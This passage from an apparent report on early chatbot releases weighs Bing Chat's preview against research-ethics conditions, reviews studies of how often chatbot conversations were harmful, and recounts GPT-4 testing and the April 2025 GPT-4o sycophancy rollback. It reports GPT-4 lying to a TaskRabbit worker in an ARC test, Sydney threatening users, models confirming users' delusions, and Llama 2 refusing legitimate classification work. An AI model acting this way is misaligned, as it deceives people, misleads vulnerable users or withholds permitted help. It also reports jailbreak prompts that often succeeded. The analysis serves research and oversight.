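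He also dropped the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can compare the two for a technology whose effects are mostly unknown. He required only that people could reasonably expect some social benefit.

In *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (2023), Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues applied the conditions to robots and monitoring devices in warehouses. They found "avoid harm" too general to be much use until they listed the harms particular to work, such as losing skills or having an employer track one's sleep. For a chatbot, the list would include false accusations, emotional distress and dangerous advice.

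### Judging the Bing Chat preview

The table applies the sixteen conditions to the first weeks of Bing Chat's preview, from 7 February 2023. The wording of the conditions is slightly shortened.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Unmet | Microsoft could have paid people to hold long conversations before the launch |
| Monitoring, with care for privacy | Partly met | Microsoft noticed drift within about a week, but apparently missed the complaint from India |
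| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met | It capped conversations and changed the metaprompt within about ten days |
| Containment of risks | Partly met | The chatbot could only search and write, but long conversations were possible until 17 February |
| Deliberate, gradual scaling up | Partly met | There was a waitlist, but a million people had access within about two weeks |
| Flexibility, and no lock-in | Partly met | The metaprompt was easy to change, but Microsoft was soon adding the chatbot to other products |
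| No damage to society's resilience | Met | Ordinary web search was still available |
| Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met | Direct answers with links to sources were likely to be useful |
| Clear responsibilities | Partly met | Microsoft answered for the preview, but nobody seems to have been in charge of acting on the Indian complaint |
| Informed subjects | Partly met | Testers knew it was a preview, but Microsoft couldn't warn them about behaviour it hadn't looked for |
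| Democratic approval | Unmet | No public authority had to approve the preview |
| Influence for the subjects | Partly met | Complaints helped to loosen the limits, but testers had no say in whether the preview continued |
| Freedom to withdraw | Partly met | Testers could stop at any time, but people the chatbot wrote about could not |
| Protection of vulnerable subjects | Partly met | An account can help to keep out children, but it can't identify an adult in distress |
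| Fair sharing of risks and benefits | Partly met | Testers got a free tool and Microsoft got data, but someone the chatbot lied about got only the risk |
| Reversible harm, or compensation | Partly met | Most of the known harm was a passing shock, and there was no known plan to compensate anyone |

Several of these verdicts could reasonably be one step higher or lower. Adding them up would be a mistake, because van de Poel intended the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. He regards each condition as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it.

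Microsoft's failure to use other ways of learning about the risks matters most, partly because it led to other failures. If Microsoft had tried long conversations before the launch, it would probably have limited them from the beginning and warned testers about them. It had done a lot of red teaming but left out this easy and fairly obvious test.

The next most serious problem is how quickly Microsoft expanded access. Mims reports that in the week after Microsoft introduced the limits, it announced versions of the chatbot for Skype and for the mobile versions of Bing and its Edge browser. Microsoft had hardly had time to find out whether the limits worked. With a waitlist, it could have held the number of testers steady for a month, losing very little except some of its lead over Google.

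Microsoft deserves less blame for the lack of democratic approval. In February 2023 it had no suitable public body to ask, and nearly every consumer product would also fail to meet this requirement. Defenders of early release could also reject the requirement itself, because a government that had to approve each new version of a chatbot would be slow and might judge the chatbot's politics instead of its safety.

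People became less free to withdraw as chatbots spread from previews to workplaces. Hosseini and colleagues point out that employees can feel obliged to accept an officially voluntary technology because they don't want to stand out. A Bing tester who was upset by Sydney could close the window, but an office worker whose employer has adopted a chatbot may not have that choice.

By these standards the preview was a defensible idea, but Microsoft carried it out too early and on too many people. Van de Poel's conditions would have allowed the same preview a few months later, after longer tests and with perhaps 30,000 testers at first.

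### Mollen's analysis of real-world research

Mollen applies the same four principles to research that developers conduct outside the laboratory, leaving aside the idea that every new technology is a social experiment. He agrees with OpenAI and Microsoft that developers can learn some things about a model only through such research, but he thinks the usual protections for research subjects are missing or hard to apply.

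Under non-maleficence, he notes that researchers may not know whom a trial has affected, in which case they can't compensate anyone. He counts harms to society as well as to individuals, including the energy that large models consume. He also doubts that finding a problem will lead to a fix. Engineers can redesign a toaster or a car after an accident, but a language model has no single part to replace to prevent one bad answer. Many organisations that try out a model only pay for access to it, so they can change how they use it or stop, but they can't alter the model.

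This doubt matters because the case for early release depends on feedback making the next system safer. The record from 2022 and 2023 partly supports Mollen. OpenAI could not yet correct false statements about people, and users could still bring Sydney back. But Meta used public conversations to improve BlenderBot 3 considerably, and reports of hostile replies from Bing became rarer after Microsoft's changes. Companies found it much easier to make a problem rarer, at least in ordinary use, than to remove it.

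On beneficence, Mollen worries that private companies increasingly decide what researchers learn about AI. They may prefer questions that lead to revenue over questions about the environment or society, and they may not share the data others need to check their results. Their choice of questions also affects safety. A company has more reason to study why users leave, for example, than whether the most devoted users are lonelier after a year.

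The principle of autonomy covers more than initial consent. In a public place or at work, people may not know about a trial, and avoiding it may be difficult or impossible. They may also want to withdraw their data afterwards, which is particularly hard once a model has been trained on it.

On the principle of justice, Mollen warns that companies may test where there is less oversight and people have the least protection. There is no evidence that Microsoft chose India for its Sydney trial for that reason, though the trial could look like an example. The company also had many users there to learn from. Researchers will find it hard to protect vulnerable subjects if they don't know who their subjects are, as with a teenager who used a companion chatbot under a false age.

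Mollen also cites Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University, who has pointed out that people running real-world trials can avoid democratic accountability. The rules that bind scientific researchers often don't apply to companies. A company can collect data without the consent a university would need, and university researchers may then use that data once it is public. The rules for researchers didn't cover Koko's trial of GPT-3 in emotional support messages.

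In his dissertation, *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) goes further and argues that researchers can't uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw in real-world research without severely altering the practice. He is clearly right about cameras and experimental lighting in public streets, two of his examples, but these protections are easier to provide with a chatbot. Bing's testers had joined a waitlist and signed in with an account, so Microsoft could have shown each of them a proper description of the trial, asked for consent, and let them withdraw and take their data with them. This was feasible for everyone in the trial, though it would not have protected people outside it.

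### Whether "experiment" is the right word

Google's leaders hoped the word "experiment" would make people more forgiving, according to the company's employees, while Mims used it as an accusation. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the ethics of experimental technology, notes that people often use the term pejoratively when they think of the experiment's subject as a guinea pig.

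The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that the idea of a social experiment adds nothing to the moral argument and draws attention to how people talk about a technology, away from whether it is morally acceptable. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), he criticised three possible reasons for adopting the idea. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press' summary of a textbook chapter, explains that the idea replaces the hard question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the possibly easier one of whether it is an ethically acceptable social experiment. Peterson worries that we may then have answered a different question.

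Van de Poel had answered Peterson's original objection in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). To Peterson's example of President Truman's use of the atomic bomb, he replied that it clearly mattered whether there were other ways to stop the war, and that the traditional question leaves this out. He gave a more general answer in his later framework. People usually judge whether a technology is acceptable by trying to predict its effects, which they can't do for a very new technology. They can still judge whether someone is introducing it carefully, in small steps, with a way to stop.

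Van de Poel's way of asking is more useful for Bing Chat. A search chatbot is probably acceptable, but knowing that doesn't help anyone decide whether a million people should have had access to Bing Chat in February 2023. Peterson could correctly reply that we can ask whether it was acceptable to release the chatbot in that way without mentioning experiments. The duty not to expose people to avoidable risks is an ordinary one, and calling the release an experiment doesn't create it. The comparison with experiments is helpful mainly because it supplies a ready list of things to check, which medical researchers assembled after many scandals.

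Comparing a public release to an experiment can also mislead. Kroes (2016), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, observes that a traditional experimenter controls the system under study from outside it, but nobody stands outside society when a new technology is introduced. Bing Chat is an unusually clear example, because news coverage of the chatbot affected its later answers. Microsoft could rewrite the chatbot's instructions or close the preview, but it could not control the coverage or reverse Google's decision to release Bard.

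### Drug trials

Riedl and Kidd both drew on medicine and public health, and *New Technologies as Social Experiments* contrasts the launch of the iPhone with the decade or so of trials that a new cancer drug needs. ChatGPT's launch had no stages like those for a new drug, which a company usually tests on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then several thousand, and can't sell until it has convinced a regulator.

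A chatbot company couldn't simply copy this system. Unlike a drug, a chatbot changes after its trial whenever the company rewrites its system prompt or retrains the model, so an old result may no longer apply, as happened with Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot. A chatbot that spent ten years in trials would be badly out of date by the end. Medical researchers also generally know more about the possible harms, as van de Poel points out, so they can tell volunteers what they are agreeing to.

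Other parts of the system would transfer more easily. A company can add users in steps, compare them with people who don't have the product, and let somebody outside the company stop the trial. The Declaration of Helsinki also requires researchers to register a study in a public database and publish the results. Van de Poel's sixteen conditions include neither requirement. This is a weakness when they are used to judge chatbots, because a company could satisfy all sixteen and still keep nearly everything it learned to itself.

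### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes rules for testing AI in real-world conditions. Mollen describes the rules for testing high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets developers try out a product under a regulator's supervision. Researchers must obtain informed consent, give vulnerable people additional protection, protect personal data and delete the data of anyone who withdraws. They must also state who is responsible for what. They must write a plan with the aims and duration of the test, register it in an EU-wide database and submit it to the authorities that supervise the market.

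These terms come close to van de Poel's conditions, and the database restores one of the requirements he dropped. But they would have had little effect on the releases of 2022 and 2023. They apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for, such as selecting job applicants. A general chatbot that people use for recipes, essays and emotional support doesn't easily fit that category. The terms also assume a planned test with an end date, whereas a research preview can stay open indefinitely and gradually become a product.

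Participants' consent doesn't protect other people either. Mollen cites two scholars, Anaïs Resseguier and Fabienne Ufert, who want ethics reviews of AI research to consider harm to communities, society and the environment, and to continue after a system is in use. The Act does require companies to monitor systems once they are on the market, report serious malfunctions, and correct or withdraw faulty systems, but only for systems in the high-risk category.

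Mollen sees disadvantages in compulsory rules. They can encourage box-ticking, they cost money to enforce, and consent is hard to obtain from people researchers can't identify. He also considers voluntary measures, such as ethics training and independent advisory boards. These may persuade researchers to care about the people they study, but they offer no protection if a company ignores them. Google, for example, released Bard despite its own reviewers' warnings.

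## How common troubling conversations were (records from 2023 to 2026)

Defenders and critics of early release both argued mostly from examples, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not published how often their chatbots threatened, misled or upset people. News reports can show that a conversation happened but not how common such conversations are, and journalists look for the strangest cases.

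To estimate how common troubling conversations are, researchers need a large set of conversations that weren't chosen for being strange, and a consistent way to label them. Two academic groups began building open collections in April 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of their own users in 2025 and 2026.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations that people had on a free website between April and August 2023. Visitors did not have to register and could talk to any of 25 models or compare two side by side. The conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses, a rough guide to the number of people.

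The team labelled the conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool, a program that scores text for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. A conversation counted as flagged if the tool flagged any message in it, from the user or the model. The tool flagged 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. It flagged 33,968 for sexual content and 863 for self-harm, so fewer than one in a thousand of all conversations were flagged for self-harm.

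The rates varied enormously between models:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The larger Vicuna model's replies were flagged eight times as often as the smaller one's, but its users also sent flagged messages seven times as often, so most of the difference seems to come from what people asked for. The model still matters. Llama 2's users sent flagged messages about as often as GPT-3.5's users did, yet Llama 2 rarely gave flagged replies. But its caution was excessive, and it refused almost every time the researchers asked it to help classify harmful text.

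The 5% figure is a poor estimate for chatbots in general. Zheng and colleagues describe most of the site's visitors as hobbyists and researchers trying the latest models, and they suspect that some people used scripts to submit batches of near-identical prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a later analysis of the English conversations, treats them as evaluation sessions in which users tend to start with adversarial or explicit prompts. These visitors probably produced more flagged text than ordinary users would have. But the moderation tool missed many harmful messages that the researchers found by reading, so the true share in this collection is higher than 5%.

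### WildChat

For the second collection, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They checked each turn with two programs, OpenAI's moderation tool and an open-source one called Detoxify.

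| Flagged as toxic by | Users' messages | Chatbot's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| OpenAI's tool | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| At least one program | 10.46% | 6.58% |

The share of toxic user messages is 3.73% if both Detoxify and OpenAI's tool must flag a message, and about 10.4% if one flag is enough. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one program had flagged and judged most of them to be toxic, which supports the higher figure. Even that is probably too low. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of all user messages, including 62% of those that OpenAI's tool flagged (3.73 out of 6.05). If it flagged 62% of all toxic messages, and everything it flagged was toxic, the true share would be 8.12% divided by 0.62, or about 13%. This estimate is rough because both programs probably miss the same kinds of subtle text and some of their flags are mistakes.

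Users often wanted the messages that count as toxic in this sense. OpenAI's tool classified about 89% of the toxic user messages as sexual. Many people were writing fiction, and some pasted in prompts from the internet designed to get around the model's refusals. The most common of these prompts appears 3,903 times, from only 211 users, and worked in 62% of cases. An adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one may have broken OpenAI's rules, but that is a different experience from being threatened after asking an ordinary question, as some Bing users were.

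Like the visitors to the other site, WildChat's users were not typical. Zhao and colleagues think that many worked in IT or found the service through Reddit, and that its anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required an account.

The collection is more useful for following changes over time. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users' messages. The chatbot's rate fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update to its models. This is fairly good evidence that the company could reduce toxic replies quickly, although the mix of users may also have changed.

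A later version of WildChat is larger, with 4.8 million conversations, but no more reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily activity towards the end of the collection period. The spikes looked like non-conversational traffic, so the researchers used only conversations from before September 2024.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

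Neither open collection can show what happens to a person who talks to a chatbot every day for months. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) came closer by using OpenAI's own records. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. The classifiers checked for signs of loneliness or dependence, users seeking support, and replies in which ChatGPT called someone by a pet name.

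The researchers focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT. A user qualified by being among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. About 6,000 of these users spoke mainly English. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came mainly from the top tenth of users, and for a few people they made up more than half of their conversations.

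A company that looks only at the average can't tell whether dependence is concentrated in a few users. If 0.5% of conversations show dependence, every user might have one such conversation in 200, or one user in 100 might show it in half of their conversations and everyone else in none. The second case is much more worrying for the people affected.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users. As the weeks passed, most showed no change or fewer emotional signs, while a small group showed more. OpenAI couldn't explain the increase from the records because it did not know what else was happening in these people's lives. In a separate survey of 4,076 users, only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend, but respondents were self-selected. The figures also shouldn't be applied to everyone who types to ChatGPT, because in an earlier sample most of the signs were three to ten times as common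 in voice conversations as in text.

### A four-week trial

The same team ran a randomised trial to find out whether the chatbot itself affected people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The team asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

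On average, participants felt slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes for these changes, such as holidays or the season.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, and participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT somewhat more, so isolation could partly explain the heavier use. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.217. Time spent therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation between people in that change (the square of the correlation).

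The researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, so this comparison should have been cleaner. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But the adjustment weakens the comparison. The engaging voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Voice and text users who spent equal time may therefore be different kinds of people, a problem that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

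We can probably learn little from the trial about the most devoted users of companion apps. Its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, less than half the time the average Character.AI user spent in 2024. Four weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs or choices

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate so far of how often a chatbot does something seriously wrong to a cooperative user. The study examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three kinds of risk. A chatbot might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values.

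One Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger Claude model then graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe risk. For beliefs, a chatbot confirming a delusion about a government plot would be graded severe. The stronger model also graded how vulnerable the user seemed and checked for signs that a distortion had taken place, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

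| Finding | Share of conversations | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting beliefs | 0.076% | 760 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 480 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 180 |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | About 3,300 |

The delusions usually began with a suspicion that the user brought to Claude. The user asked whether it was crazy, Claude enthusiastically confirmed it, and the suspicion grew. Claude rarely invented the delusion itself. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of stalking, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is misleading or bad for them.

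The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A chatbot that people use mainly for programming will therefore have a low overall rate, even if its rate for conversations about relationships is high.

The researchers found that over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of human grades. By that measure, a conversation that a person called moderate and the model called severe would count as agreement, so the severe rate could still be inaccurate. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to grading. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise rate. They saw each conversation on its own, so they could not tell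 whether a user later acted on the advice, and they think the two rates for actual distortion are probably too low.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief were also unusually satisfied, but those who had acted against their values were not. A user may well approve of an answer that confirms a false belief, such as that the neighbours are spying on them. This is a serious problem for any company that measures safety by user approval, as Microsoft seemed to when it reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were positive.

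The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Newer models may have behaved worse, users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started giving ratings.

### Turning a share into a number of people

Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. One person may have several of these conversations, so the number of people affected could be lower. In October 2025 OpenAI instead estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance, which is closer to what a health service would want to know.

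Such an estimate is very sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. Suppose that a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's number in late 2025, and that a classifier flags 0.1% of them as showing signs of a crisis. That is 800,000 people. But some of them are false alarms, and the classifier has missed other people who are in trouble. If $\pi$ is the true share of users in crisis, $s$ the share of those users whom the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of all other users whom it flags by mistake, then the share it flags is

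$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the users who are in crisis. The answer then depends almost entirely on the false alarms:

| Other users flagged by mistake | True share in crisis | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | 0.063% | 500,000 |
| 9 in 10,000 (0.09%) | 0.013% | 100,000 |
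| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 0% | 0 |

All four classifiers would look excellent in an ordinary test, since each correctly classifies at least 99.9% of the people who are not in crisis. A company that checked 1,000 such people by hand would expect zero or one false alarms, and could not tell which of the four classifiers it had.

The company would do better to have experts read a random sample of the flagged cases. If half were real, the classifier would have found 400,000 people in crisis. Counting the people it missed would be much harder, because the company would have to search among the 799 million users the classifier didn't flag.

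The number of conversations flagged also depends on the rule for combining messages. Zheng and colleagues flagged a conversation if any message in it looked harmful. Phang and colleagues warn that such a rule produces more false alarms in long conversations. Microsoft also saw Bing drift in long conversations, so a crude classifier could exaggerate the effect of length.

A yearly total also can't be calculated from a weekly figure alone. If 500,000 people are in crisis each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 500,000, if they are the same people every week, to 26 million, if they are different people each week. None of these numbers measures how many people the chatbot harmed, because many would have been in crisis without it.

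### What Reddit users thought of new models

Public opinion is easier to measure than harm, but it doesn't show how common troubling conversations were. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 on 20 Reddit forums about AI. They used a language model to classify posts that mentioned only one chatbot or company as positive, neutral or negative. On 150 posts that people had also labelled, the model matched the majority label fairly well, with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

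Overall, 38% of the posts were negative and 20% were positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues link this fall to the popularity of Anthropic's programming tool.

People on these forums also complain about usage limits, prices and the loss of a model they liked, and they may be more patient with a new product than an established one, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI's early chatbots were safer than its later ones. ChatGPT got its mildest reception at about the time Stack Overflow banned its answers for being wrong too often. The study is good evidence that users react strongly when a company changes a model, as Replika's users did in 2023. It has little bearing on Bing Chat, because Microsoft is not among the nine companies it covers.

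### Applying the figures to 2022 and 2023

In 2023 people often asked chatbots for text that the companies didn't want the models to produce, and the models often supplied it. Most of that text was sexual, and much of it went to users who were trying to get it. This supports the companies' complaint that provocative users caused many of the bad outputs, but not the further claim that ordinary users had little to worry about. Neither open collection of conversations measured how often a chatbot became hostile to someone who had asked it an ordinary question.

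The evidence on Bing Chat is especially thin. WildChat includes conversations with GPT-4, but without Bing's hidden instructions or search results, both of which probably helped produce the Sydney persona. Only 3.7% of WildChat's conversations went beyond ten turns. A moderation tool might also not flag a declaration of love or an argument about what year it is, since neither is obviously hateful, violent or sexual.

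Yusuf Mehdi's claim of "literally a handful" of disturbing conversations among a million testers remains unconfirmed, and Anthropic's figures give some reason to doubt it as an estimate of all such cases. If each tester had held one conversation, and something went seriously wrong as rarely as Claude showed a severe risk of distorting beliefs in 2025, there would have been 760 cases. Most testers would never have seen one. There is no particular reason to think Bing's rate was the same, and it could have been higher or lower.

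The collections are also a poor guide to how common hallucinations were. The moderation tools checked for offensive text but not for factual errors, so they would have passed a polite answer full of invented court cases. There is even less data on companion apps. Lee and Joseph collected millions of Character.AI's opening messages but not the conversations that followed, so their data can't show how often a character encouraged a user to harm themselves.

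The companies could have answered many of these questions at the time. Meta published a rate for BlenderBot 3, and outsiders could see how much it changed when it was based on paid raters' judgments instead of users' complaints. Microsoft held the records of Bing's first weeks and could have had people label a random sample of a few thousand long conversations. Some later logs still exist. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses conversations from Bing Copilot (Bing Chat's later name) that could not be released.

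## Pre-release testing and the GPT-4o update (2023 to 2025)

OpenAI spent about two weeks red teaming ChatGPT before releasing it to the public, and at least six months testing and adjusting GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out on 14 March 2023. Other companies soon promised similar checks, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI had written rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, passed OpenAI's checks, but its replies were so flattering to users that the company withdrew it within days.

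### What the experts tested in GPT-4

OpenAI published its findings in the *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to the card, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They worked with early versions of the model, including one with very few safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and decide what to measure, and ran more rounds of testing as it added safeguards.

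The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, reported that nobody had compared the speeds rigorously, so this finding is rough. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the testers, told Gaulkin that she had spent about 10 hours with the model and "didn't think it was that scary". In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short programs but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them.

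The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could obtain money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at this. In one of ARC's tasks, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC had set up the task, so the exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but not that it would do so in ordinary use.

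ARC never had the final version of GPT-4, which was better at some of the relevant skills, and could not train the model further for the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement about the released model would require ARC to test the final version with that further training. OpenAI's own staff did test the launch version for weaknesses on 10 March, four days before the release.

OpenAI also admitted that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it chose them favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The system card lists twelve areas of risk, from hallucinations to economic effects. The list does not include chatbots threatening users or declaring love for them, although Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, had done both a month earlier.

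### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

The system card was unusually frank for its time. It showed harmful answers from an early version of GPT-4 beside the launch version's refusals. OpenAI had chosen the examples, however, and warned that they did not show the full range of problems. John Burden, who studied AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had not seen a developer write so much about these risks in a real system. He also warned that internal testing could create pressure to "shove things under the rug".

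OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 did not cover the model's ability to interpret images or any further training that customers might do. OpenAI sensibly published few details of the weapons tests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. This made it harder for outsiders to explain failures. For example, they could not check whether Microsoft's version of GPT-4 had received less safety training than the one OpenAI released.

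According to the card, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might speed up the race between AI companies, and how to reduce that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI had already delayed the launch for about six months, partly because of the same worry, and it called its forecasting method experimental. It published the prediction but did not wait any longer.

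The early releases can't have prompted the expert testing, because OpenAI started recruiting experts three months before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI did use data from ChatGPT to reduce GPT-4's hallucinations, and OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) states that the company also trained the model on feedback from ChatGPT's users. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers and 82% less likely to comply with requests for forbidden content. This is the most direct evidence that releasing ChatGPT early helped make a later system safer. However, OpenAI did not report how much of the improvement came from users' feedback, and GPT-4 was also a more capable model.

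### Promises to the White House and a public test

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to report publicly on what the models could do and where they failed, and to make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, which applied only to future models more powerful than those already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

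The commitments look like a general version of what OpenAI had just done with GPT-4. ChatGPT's popularity probably explains some of the government's interest. The commitments came after the failures of 2022 and early 2023, but neither their text nor other evidence links them to a particular one.

In August 2023 a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, invited attendees to try to make eight companies' language models fail. The White House supported the event. In 50-minute sessions, 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. Many of them were people a company would not have thought to recruit. But sessions that short could not have shown how a chatbot behaves after two hours with the same person, which was the problem in Bing's best-known case. The event was a response to the arrival of public chatbots in general, but there is no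 good evidence that Bing's failures or any other incident prompted it.

### The first frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Both set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards for a model that crossed one.

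Anthropic assigned models to safety levels, placing its existing models at level 2 and reserving level 3 for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower.

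Unlike Google with Bard, the two companies had specified in advance a result that would make them stop. However, the dangers they measured were closer to the ones ARC and the weapons experts had looked for in GPT-4 than to anything that had happened to users. Sydney's threats, Tessa's dieting advice and ChatGPT's invented court cases would all have fallen far below the thresholds. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the companies wrote the frameworks because of the early releases. (Both companies were still using versions of them in 2026.)

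### The update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dozens of outside red teamers helped test the model, and OpenAI thanked them by name in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Over the following year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It published system cards for big new launches, but regarded the April 2025 update as fairly subtle and did not announce it beforehand. It started sending the update to users on 24 April and finished the next day.

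Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it. It even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Someone who was really ill could have made the same request. Unlike Tessa, which had volunteered its dieting advice, GPT-4o was agreeing with the user.

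This behaviour is called sycophancy. OpenAI had mentioned it by name in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, noting that it could get worse as models grew. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the switch took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). By then the update had been available for up to five days in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI has not reported how many conversations were affected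 or whether anyone came to harm.

### How the update passed its tests

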